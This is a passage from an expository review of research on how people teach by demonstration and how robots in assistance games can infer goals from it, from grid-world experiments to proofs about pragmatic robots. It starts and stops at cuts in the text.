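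People who work together can also discover misunderstandings. An observer who takes a fast movement to mean "near" can keep doing so through all 36 clips because nobody corrects them. A partner who made the same mistake would end up at the wrong target on the first attempt and could then ask or change the code. The pairs who matched tubes by weight got this kind of feedback from their scale after every attempt.

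## Grid-world experiments that compare doing a task with showing it

A motion tracker can measure how high someone lifts a cup, but nobody can calculate exactly how high the best lift would have been, because there is no agreed way to weigh an aching arm against a possible spill. Researchers who wanted an exact measure therefore moved from limbs to grid worlds, in which people press keys to steer a marker across squares on a screen. The experimenters decide how many points each square is worth, so a computer can calculate the value of every move:

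value of a move = points for the move + γ × value of the best next move

The discount factor γ is slightly below one, which makes later points worth a little less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the marker is three steps from a goal worth 10 points. A step toward the goal is worth 9.80, while a step away from it is worth 9.61 because it makes the route two steps longer. In the noisily optimal model with a temperature of 0.08, someone who only wanted the points would be about 11 times as likely to step toward the goal as away from it. Someone who often steps away probably wants something besides points. The experimenters know which people they asked to teach, so they can check whether teaching explains the detours.

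### Choosing a path for what it reveals

In the 2016 model by Ho and colleagues, a demonstration is a whole path. The demonstrator chooses a path with probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability that a literal learner would assign to the true reward function after seeing that path. To calculate P, they work out how a noisily optimal person would move under each candidate reward function. They list the paths up to a maximum length, leave out those that such a person would almost never take, and apply Bayes' rule to the rest.

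As an illustration, take three goals on an open board. Goal A is one square to the right of the start and one up, goal B is two squares to the right, and goal C is one to the right and one down. People may cross one goal on the way to another, so reaching A does not settle which goal they want. Suppose that somebody who is just doing the task is four times as likely to make any given move towards their goal as any given move away from it. (This corresponds to a temperature of about 1.4 if each step costs a point.)

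Somebody who wants A can go up and then right, or right and then up. The table shows how likely a person with each goal is to make those moves. With goal B, for example, only a step to the right brings the person closer at first, so the four possible moves have weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and a step up has a probability of 1/7. After a step up, right and down both lead towards B, so a step to the right has a probability of 4/10.

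| Person's goal | Up, then right | Right, then up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4/10 × 4/7 = 0.229 | 4/10 × 4/7 = 0.229 |
| B | 1/7 × 4/10 = 0.057 | 4/7 × 1/7 = 0.082 |
| C | 1/10 × 4/10 = 0.040 | 4/10 × 1/7 = 0.057 |
| Observer's belief in A | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Somebody doing the task takes the two routes equally often. If these are the only options, somebody showing it goes up first 53 per cent of the time when α is 1, 77 per cent when α is 10 and 92 per cent when α is 20. If two paths are equally likely under the true goal, the one that is less likely under every other goal always leaves the observer more certain of the true goal. Ho and colleagues prove this for two goals, and the same argument works for three.

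The formula doesn't penalize extra steps. In this example, a person could also go up twice, then right, then back down to A. That path takes twice as many steps and raises the observer's belief only from 0.70 to 0.74, but the formula still ranks it above both direct routes. Ho and colleagues therefore predict that people will loop and backtrack when extra steps carry almost no penalty.

### Showing where a goal is, and which tiles are safe

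For their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded one whose data were incomplete. The board had three possible goals, and the conference version of the paper lists nine rounds, three for each goal. People in the "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. People in the "showing" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path.

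For two of the goals, the model predicted that people showing the task would choose a different route from people just doing it. Those showing the task took the route that made their goal clearer on an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for those doing it, which is a large difference (Cohen's d of about 1.0). This difference is more striking because reaching a goal already revealed which one it was, so the partner hardly needed the clearer route.

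A single disambiguating path is weak evidence of teaching. An observer who thought doing and showing equally likely would raise the probability of showing only to 63 per cent after seeing one. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, yet people who were showing changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 of 3 rounds, against 0.26 for people who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that the extra turns make the final approach look more direct, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

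The second experiment used a lesson that the observer could apply elsewhere. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action* that if an observer only has to repeat the same task on the same board, the demonstrator can just do the task well and let the observer copy every move. So they gave points to colours instead of places. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and the yellow goal was worth 10 points.

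Another 60 people took part. The researchers excluded two for missing data, leaving 29 in each group. Everyone first practised with all eight reward functions, then played one round with each, knowing which colours were safe. People in the showing group also knew that somebody else would watch their path and use what it taught them on a different board, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

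| Average | Doing | Showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Both groups won about the same number of points, because a detour over safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when signalling carries almost no penalty, and cannot test how much they would give up to teach.

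Ho and colleagues found that the showing model described the showing group better than ordinary planning did, even when they allowed the ordinary planner to behave more randomly. However, they fitted the models separately to each reward function, and the best-fitting value of α, which represents how consistently people teach, ranged from 1 to 20 for the showing group. The results therefore do not give designers the single value that a pragmatic learner would need.

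### An ordinary learner gains from being taught

Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes nobody is teaching. It starts with a guess at each colour's value and adjusts it step by step to make the demonstrated path as probable as possible. On average, the values it recovered were closer to the true ones when it learned from people showing the task than from people doing it. The same was true of paths that the two models generated.

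The paper shows the size of this gain only in a graph, but the 2020 paper gives a number for a related gain. Ho and colleagues gave the same tile demonstrations to three simulated observers, one literal, one pragmatic and one unsure whether the person was teaching. All three learned more from showing than from doing. The unsure observer's belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher after showing. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the tile data and also found that a literal learner did better with people who were teaching.

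A literal learner benefits because the demonstrator in effect chooses the path with such a learner in mind. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a white tile and an orange one, the temperature is 1, and the learner initially gives orange an even chance of being safe. The person steps on orange half the time if it is safe, but only 12 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. One step onto orange therefore raises the learner's belief that it is safe to 0.81, a second to 0.95 and a third to 0.99. The learner wrongly treats these steps as three separate decisions by somebody who wants points, but it still reaches the right conclusion.

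Danger is harder to show because the demonstrator has to avoid dangerous tiles. In the same example, one step onto white instead of orange raises the belief that orange is dangerous to only 0.64, and three such steps raise it to 0.85. A teacher can compensate by passing close to the dangerous colour several times without entering it.

The gain also depends on which rewards the learner considers possible. Ho and colleagues let the algorithm give a positive value only to the goal tile, so it could not conclude that the person enjoyed walking on orange. Without that restriction, a literal learner might draw that conclusion from a loop over orange tiles, so the result does not show that a robot can safely learn from every exaggerated demonstration. For example, a robot that watches a cook wash their hands for a minute may need to assume beforehand that the cook is not washing for enjoyment.

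### Planning for the observer's beliefs

The 2016 formula chooses among complete paths and ignores what they cost. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model that plans one step at a time and combines both concerns:

reward for showing = points for the move + κ × (observer's belief in the truth after the move − belief before it)

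The number κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. The demonstrator plans over the marker's position and the observer's beliefs together, so the best move from a square depends on what the observer has already learned.

In the orange-tile example, if κ is 10 and the demonstrator only has to teach that one colour, the first step onto orange earns 3.1 points for teaching, the second 1.4 and the third 0.4. If each visit also lost the demonstrator one point, they would stop after two. Ignoring discounting, the teaching gains over a whole demonstration add up to κ times the difference between the observer's final and initial beliefs, so going in circles earns nothing unless the observer ends up surer. The trade-off between teaching and losing points is much the same as the one in Pezzulo and colleagues' theory of signalling, with points in place of muscular effort.

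Ho and colleagues refitted the 2016 tile data and compared the new model with a version in which the observer learns nothing from the moves. The new model fitted reliably better for seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing the task, but for only one when they were doing it. In 2020, Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison for each person, scoring how much better the full model fitted than ordinary planning. The full model's extra flexibility alone should produce an average score of about 3. The average was 3.5 for people doing the task and 13.5 for people showing it.

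Scores in the showing group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Someone one standard deviation below the average scored 4.7, hardly more than a typical person who was not teaching. So being asked to teach does not make everyone teach the way the model describes.

### When signalling costs points

Ho and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 80 people, who gained 50 points for reaching the goal but lost one for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the marker two squares instead of one, which let it pass over a red tile. Strong jumpers did this three times out of four, and weak ones once in four. All participants knew which kind they had. In the showing group, a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the demonstrator won or lost 50 points depending on the answer.

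People who were showing the task made 0.7 more jumps per round than people who were only doing it, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Ordinary jumps let the observer count how often the tiles work. A risky jump also reveals how strong the demonstrator believes the jumper is. People who try to jump over a red tile lose an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one. If they would lose 4 points by walking around it, the jump only makes sense when the jumper is strong.

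Even a failed attempt can therefore be informative. Suppose someone would risk the jump 60 per cent of the time with strong jumpers and 10 per cent of the time with weak ones. After a failure, an observer who only counts outcomes would lower their belief that the jumper is strong from 0.50 to 0.25, while one who also considers why the person tried would raise it to 0.67. Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for each kind of observer, and only those who expected the observer to consider their reasons took more risks than people who were just doing the task. This is some of the best evidence that people think about how an observer will interpret their choices, because just giving more examples would not require taking the risk.

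It is also evidence that people will give up points to teach, although they gave up few compared with the 50 at stake. The model comparison is less clear-cut here than with the coloured tiles, because the teaching model fit even the doing group reliably better than ordinary planning did, though by a much smaller margin than in the showing group. A better fit by the teaching model is therefore not enough to show that someone is teaching.

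Another explanation for loops is that they attract attention. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* tested this idea in a game where a sender moves to their own goal while indicating a different square to a receiver. The pair earned ten points minus the number of steps in the message, and 60 pairs played 120 rounds each. The experimenters ran the study twice:

| How the sender marked the receiver's square | Share of messages | Receiver found it |
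| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the direct route to enter it, then continued | 64% and 55% | 87% and 88% |
| Moved back and forth between it and the next square | 21% and 27% | 63% and 76% |
| Just passed through it | 15% and 18% | 42% and 29% |

In the researchers' model, the receiver expects a marker to keep going straight and finds a turn surprising and a reversal even more so. The sender uses surprising moves to indicate the square, while a penalty for each step keeps the message short. The model reproduced people's messages well, but the researchers compared it only with simpler versions of itself, not with a model in which the sender plans for the observer's inferences.

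The two accounts differ on where people should make loops on coloured tiles. Ho and colleagues found loops where safe colours met, which is where loops reveal the most. If loops only attracted attention, people could make them anywhere. Surprise may still help an observer notice which part of the path to think about.

### Does it help to know that somebody is teaching?

In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 tile demonstrations to new people to test whether observers interpret a demonstration differently when they are told its purpose. Each observer saw one demonstration and judged which of the three colours were safe. The researchers told half the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. They said this about both kinds of demonstration, so it was sometimes false. In 2020 they did the same with the jumper tiles and 320 observers.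 The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

| | Coloured tiles | Jumper tiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The demonstrator was showing, not just doing | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| The observer was told that the demonstrator was teaching | 1.14 | No reliable effect |

If an observer would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 raises accuracy to about 82 per cent, and multiplying them by 1.14 raises it to about 77 per cent. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore mattered more than the observer's knowledge about it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the jumper experiment left little room for interpretation, because there were only two possible answers and showing already worked well. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, about 0.8 to 1.2, is also too wide to rule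 out an effect as small as the one for coloured tiles.

The small effect for coloured tiles does not establish that observers were reasoning pragmatically. Pragmatic reasoning should help most when the demonstrator really is teaching, and it can mislead when they are not. But telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching did not reliably help more with teaching demonstrations than with the other kind. People may watch more carefully when they hear that somebody is trying to teach them. Being told this also raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

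An experiment with infants by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), which Ho and colleagues discuss in the 2020 paper, provides better evidence against this explanation. An adult turned on a light by touching it with their head, either with free hands or while holding a blanket. When the adult had first addressed the infants, they copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult had not addressed them, whether the hands were free made no detectable difference. If being addressed had only made the infants pay closer attention, they should have copied more whether or not the adult's hands were free.

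A pragmatic learner would reason that a teacher who could have used their hands must have had a reason to use their head. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern, although they already knew the results when they built it. The example suggests that knowing a person is teaching is most useful to a robot when it can also see what else the person could have done.

### What a grid leaves out

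Every key press in a grid world takes about the same effort, so the experimenters decide how many points a person loses by signalling. This lets them calculate the trade-off exactly, but it leaves out the awkward postures and tired arms that limit signalling in physical work. A person who gives up two points to teach a partner may be less willing to hold a heavy pan in the air for the same reason.

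The models also use only the order of the squares and ignore how long a person waits on each one. In the game with senders and receivers, the experimenters replayed each path at a fixed pace to stop senders from marking a square by pausing on it. Pauses are an important part of teaching outside grid worlds, as Rohlfing and colleagues found when they studied parents demonstrating tasks to their children.

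A marker in a grid world can only move by a whole square, so these experiments also leave out small exaggerations, such as lifting a cup a few millimetres higher, that are hard to separate from ordinary variation in continuous movement. The results are therefore more relevant to a robot choosing between routes, or to a software assistant watching somebody click through menus, than to a system that has to interpret the shape of a reach.

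The experimenters also told people to show their partner something and paid them according to the partner's success, so the results describe how people teach when asked, not how often they teach unprompted. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person's incentive to teach comes from wanting the machine's help. Ho and colleagues' tile demonstrators had also practised with all eight reward functions, so they knew what the observer might get wrong. Somebody demonstrating a task to a household robot may not know which alternatives the robot is comparing.

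## Proofs and simulations of assistants that expect to be taught

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the mathematics of assistance games. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ, such as which meal the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know beforehand how likely each value is.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach. The robot's aim also stays the same as it learns more. If it learns that a person wants coffee, it brings them coffee rather than collecting coffee for itself.

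### Why a solo expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about making office supplies to illustrate the incentive to teach. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

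A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and they lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9. One paperclip and one staple are worth only 1, but the robot then infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 points more.

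For any θ above 0.5, making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, while making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better up to θ = 51/92 (about 0.55) and, by symmetry, down to 41/92 (about 0.45). So even when a robot expects the human to act like a solo expert, the human's best reply may be to act differently.

This is a proof by example, so it shows that such games exist, not that teaching always helps. In this game, teaching raises the pair's expected total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69.0 to 69.3, because most people have a clear preference and their ordinary choice already reveals it.

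Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators on a grid with several rewarding areas, using 500 random reward settings. The experts went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teachers visited other good areas too, and the robot lost less reward when it later acted alone.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection cannot tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path. The robot was a literal learner throughout, so the simulation measures the value of a better teacher, not of a pragmatic robot.

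### A robot that interprets waiting

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, changed the robot as well. Their model has two parts:

P(human's action | goal, robot's belief) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the team)

robot's new belief in a goal ∝ P(human's action | goal, robot's belief) × old belief

The number β is the inverse of the temperature in the noisily optimal model, so a higher β means that the person chooses the best action more reliably. An action's value includes the help that the robot will give after seeing it. The human's best action therefore depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human chooses. A solution is a way for the human to act and a way for the robot to interpret those actions that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues calculate it by working backwards from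 the last step of the task.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially expects them to want salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When the person pauses, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot continues making salad after the same pause.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four recipes, all equally likely at first. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one.

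| How careful the simulated person is | Solo expert with a literal robot | Teacher with a pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

With a very careless person, neither pair did much better than picking a recipe at random. The large gains at higher β come from changing both partners at once, so the table can't be used to tell how much the robot's interpretation contributed. The simulated person also behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed.

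A person and a robot can coordinate through more than one convention. If the person has a blue and a red button to request a blue or a red object, pressing blue for red works as long as the robot expects it. Fisac and colleagues point out that people usually settle on whichever convention stands out. Both conventions are valid mathematical solutions, however, and a robot that computes the one the person isn't using will misunderstand every request.

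### Faster planning, and which partner produced the gain

These solutions were slow to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method treats the pair as a single planner, which has to consider every rule the human might use to choose an action for each goal. With three possible actions, there are 27 such rules when the goals are three recipes and 729 when they are six.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search. At each step of the calculation, the planner has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. Since the human knows the goal, the planner can work out their best action directly and ignore all the other rules, and the answer is still optimal. With three recipes and two ingredients, the calculation took 0.11 seconds instead of 395. With four or more recipes,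 the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

The new method can also represent people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the actions' values. This let Malik and colleagues vary the human and the robot separately in a kitchen with four recipes and three ingredients. The table shows how often each human-robot pair cooked the right recipe.

| Simulated person | Robot expects a flawless teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a flawless solo expert | Robot expects a noisy solo expert |
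| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawless teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Flawless solo expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy solo expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain came from the person's teaching. When the simulated person taught, a literal robot that expected a flawless expert did as well as the pragmatic robots. Only the literal robot that expected noise did worse with teachers, perhaps because it treated some of their signals as mistakes. It did best with people who acted noisily and were not teaching.

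A pragmatic robot may be more useful than these results suggest, because the robots in this test started with no preference among the recipes. A literal robot is much harder to teach when it begins with the wrong expectation.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac examine that case in their 2026 paper. They replace the circular reasoning of the 2017 model with four levels, each of which reasons about the one before:

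- **H0, the solo human**, is a literal demonstrator.
- **R1, the literal robot**, is a literal learner that also acts, and tends to choose the most helpful response.
- **H2, the teaching human**, predicts what R1 would conclude from each action *and* what it would do next, and favours actions that lead to a good joint result.
- **R3, the pragmatic robot**, is a pragmatic learner that assumes the person is H2 and chooses the best response.

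The third level, H2, differs slightly from the pedagogic demonstrator in Ho and colleagues' 2016 model, who tries to raise the learner's belief in the truth. H2 cares about the robot's belief only because it changes what the robot does, so H2 would not correct a misunderstanding that made no difference to the task.

### The inference ceiling

Suppose an action is among the best ones for two different goals, A and B. Goal A has *k* equally good best actions and goal B has *m*. A perfectly rational solo human picks at random among the best actions, so they take this one with probability 1/*k* if they want A and 1/*m* if they want B. If the robot's prior belief in A is *b*, Bayes' rule gives

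P(A | action) = (b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This belief is below 1 for any prior below 1. Assuming a more rational person cannot raise it, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality. If *k* and *m* are equal, the robot learns nothing. In the pavement example, *k* = 1, *m* = 2 and *b* = 1/2, which gives the literal learner's belief of 2/3. With more than two goals, the robot weights each goal that fits the action by that goal's prior divided by its number of best actions.

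The limit applies to a single action, and repeated walks on the pavement overcame it. But with *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, a robot that started at 0.2 would need three such choices to get past 1/2, and many tasks have fewer than three chances to make one.

### A shape the literal robot will not build

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac apply this to a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The person wants one of two shapes, and doesn't care which way it faces. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each incorrect one loses them a point:

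| Person places | Robot places | Points if the person wants the low shape | Points if the person wants the tall shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A solo human who wants the low shape has one best action, which is to place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has two, since the side and top blocks can come in either order. With *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, the literal robot's belief in the low shape after a side placement can therefore never exceed

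2b / (1 + b)

where *b* is its prior belief in the low shape. If *b* is 0.2, the limit is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. The robot then expects 0.67 points from placing its own block at the side and 1.33 from placing it on top, so it builds the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and would have finished it with a block at the side.

Somebody who wants the low shape therefore gets the tall one whatever they do. The same happens for every prior below 1/3, because the belief after a side placement then stays below 1/2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible when the person cannot steer it to the right result in the time available.

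If the prior is above 1/3, a person who teaches can get either shape from the literal robot by starting at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues, whose robots began with even beliefs. A better human strategy is enough if the robot starts undecided, but not if it starts confidently wrong.

### How the pragmatic robot escapes

The pragmatic robot considers what a human would have done to teach it. Intuitively, only the tall shape needs a block on top, so someone who wanted that shape could make this clear by starting there. Starting with a block at the side therefore suggests the low shape.

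The four levels reach the same conclusion by a less obvious route. Suppose again that the prior is 0.2. If the teaching human expected the literal robot never to slip, neither placement would seem better than the other, because the robot would finish the tall shape after both. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the teaching human imagine a literal robot that sometimes errs. If that robot's own β is 1, the options look like this:

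| Person places | Imagined robot's next block | Expected points, low shape | Expected points, tall shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | Side 34%, top 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | Side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A teaching human who wants the low shape now prefers to place a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape prefers the top. If the human places a block at the side, a pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher therefore becomes certain that the goal is the low shape and completes it, even though it initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.2.

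When rationality is less than perfect, the robot's belief rises more gradually. The next table gives the belief in the low shape after a side placement, for the same prior.

| Assumed β of the human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The pragmatic robot builds the right shape once the assumed β is slightly under 3. At a β of 3, a person choosing between two actions that differ by one point picks the better one 95 per cent of the time.

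These beliefs also depend on how error-prone the imagined robot is. If its β were 10 instead of 1, it would respond to a side placement with another side placement only about once in 800 times. The teaching human's preference for the right signal would shrink to about 0.0025 points, and the human's β would have to exceed about 545 before the pragmatic robot built the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, when the prior is below 1/3, the rationality required of the human grows exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. An imagined robot that acts almost at random also weakens the signal, because a human who wants the tall shape then has little reason to avoid the side.

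Real people are unlikely to calculate such differences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead describe the convention as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without agreeing beforehand. That makes the result more plausible for people, but it now depends on whether they find the same convention obvious rather than on whether they are rational. The robot's certainty also becomes a problem when a person who wants the tall shape starts at the side without meaning anything by it, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the literal robot safer.

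### What the one-round theorem requires

The theorem generalises the block example. It has three conditions:

1. Every goal has its own signal. The actions that a teaching human would choose for one goal must not overlap with those for any other.
2. Signalling costs nothing. After any signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
3. Both sides approach perfect rationality.

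Under these conditions, a single round of reasoning, from the literal robot to the teaching human to the pragmatic robot, gives an optimal solution to the whole game, however long it lasts. In the proof, the first signal makes the robot certain of the goal, and from then on the pair acts as a fully informed team. No strategy can earn more than such a team. Because both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by switching strategies, so further levels of reasoning are unnecessary.

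The block example meets the conditions for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Side then side earns the full two points for the low shape, and top then side earns the full two points for the tall one. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, describes the resulting robot as "corrigible by design", meaning that it responds to correction.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also provide an algorithm that checks the first two conditions and lists the signals if both hold. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, that product is 1,000. For the same problem, the original method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have to process 100 billion combinations at every step.

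However, the conditions exclude many ordinary tasks. The first condition doesn't let goals share a signal, so there can be no more goals than distinct actions. With only two placements, a third shape would break this condition. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which goals share a signal to future work. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 points to signal. Most exaggerated movements would also fail it because they take effort. The theorem fits best where people can choose between equally good ways to do something, such as which of two ingredients to prepare first.

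The paper validates its model only by calculating beliefs for a range of priors and levels of rationality. No people took part, so the calculations confirm the algebra but are not evidence that anyone would place the blocks this way. The model also leaves out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others, on the grounds that a robot that saw one would normally stop acting.

*Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides some human evidence from a similar game, in which 80 pairs rearranged coloured blocks and only one person in each pair knew the goal. When that person's first move advanced the goal, it tended to rule out more of the other goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have. The helpers passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns, apparently to gather more evidence. The robot in the block example cannot wait, and a literal robot's uncertainty would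 do less harm if it could.

### Games that have no quick solution

Assistance games are hard to solve in general, which makes an easily solved class valuable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds, where the human's goal may change between rounds. The paper's algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no practical algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

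A guarantee that covers every game is a poor guide to a typical one, and approximate methods can do well on large problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts what the person will do and searches ahead for helpful actions. In simulation, a model of a person working alone completed 71 per cent of a house, using 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it completed 80 per cent using 158.

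Laidlaw and colleagues trained this assistant to be the best partner for one fixed model that imitates human behaviour. They therefore did not have to assume that people teach. If the imitated behaviour contains signals, the assistant can learn to use them, but its performance will depend on how well the model represents the people it later works with.

### Simulated teachers and learners

The robots in the theoretical work already know how people choose actions for each goal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested whether similar ideas help when a learner must learn the skill as well as recognise the goal. Suppose a green and a red block are next to each other and a blue one is further away. A teacher who wants to show "blue next to green" could move the blue block, but it would end up near the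 red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids the ambiguity.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm taught another to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Both learned by trial and error, with rewards for reaching a goal. After each demonstration, the learner calculated, for each goal, how likely its own current strategy was to produce the same movements, then used Bayes' rule to guess which goal the teacher meant. The teacher told it whether the guess was right, and the learner kept only the demonstrations whose goals it had guessed correctly.

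Caselles-Dupré and colleagues produced a pedagogic teacher by giving it an extra reward whenever it could identify its own goal from its movements. They compared it with an ordinary teacher in 500 ambiguous situations. The ordinary teacher's demonstrations of two different goals achieved the same result 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogic teacher.

The "pragmatic" learner received the same extra reward for recognising its own goals. It learns to act in ways that differ clearly from goal to goal, which makes the teacher's goals easier to recognise. It is not quite pragmatic in the usual sense, because it does not assume that the teacher is trying to inform it. In the table of results, the combined score is the share of goals recognised multiplied by the share reached.

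| Teacher and learner | Goals recognised, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Combined score, 100 per goal | Combined score, 500 per goal | Combined score, 1,000 per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, "pragmatic" | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
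| Pedagogic, "pragmatic" | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, using both methods quadrupled the combined score. Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. It helped even when the teacher was not pedagogic, as would be expected if the learner had become better at telling goals apart rather than looking for messages. The advantage was much smaller with 1,000 demonstrations per goal, so these methods are most useful when demonstrations are scarce, although 100 for each of 35 goals is still 3,500 in total. With 10 per goal, no teacher-learner pair mastered all the goals.

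A simpler game shows what the pedagogic teacher learned. The teacher draws two coloured balls. Drawing pink then orange achieves only the first goal, while drawing orange then pink achieves the first and second goals. An ordinary teacher with the first goal used both orders, but the pedagogic teacher always drew pink first.

Learning was easier in these simulations than it would be from a person. Teacher and learner had the same kind of body, the same possible goals and the same basic design, so the learner's own strategy was a reasonable guide to the teacher's. A robot that interprets a person's movements by working out how it would move itself may misread them where its arm bends differently from the person's. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also acknowledge that neither partner modelled the other, so the teacher could not adapt to what a particular learner had misunderstood. The simulated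 teacher in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) does adapt, by observing a learner's behaviour, inferring the learner's goal and what it can perceive, and picking the demonstration it predicts will be most useful.

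## What it costs to misjudge whether a person is teaching

In most simulations of assistance games, the person behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes. In a real kitchen, the robot can't be sure whether the cook is teaching it or just cooking. Milli and Dragan compared the mistake of assuming a person is teaching when they aren't with the opposite mistake, and concluded that a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, is the safer choice.

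### The payoff ranking

Their argument covers any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, which can be the points they earn together or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward. If U(person, robot) is the average payoff of a pair, then

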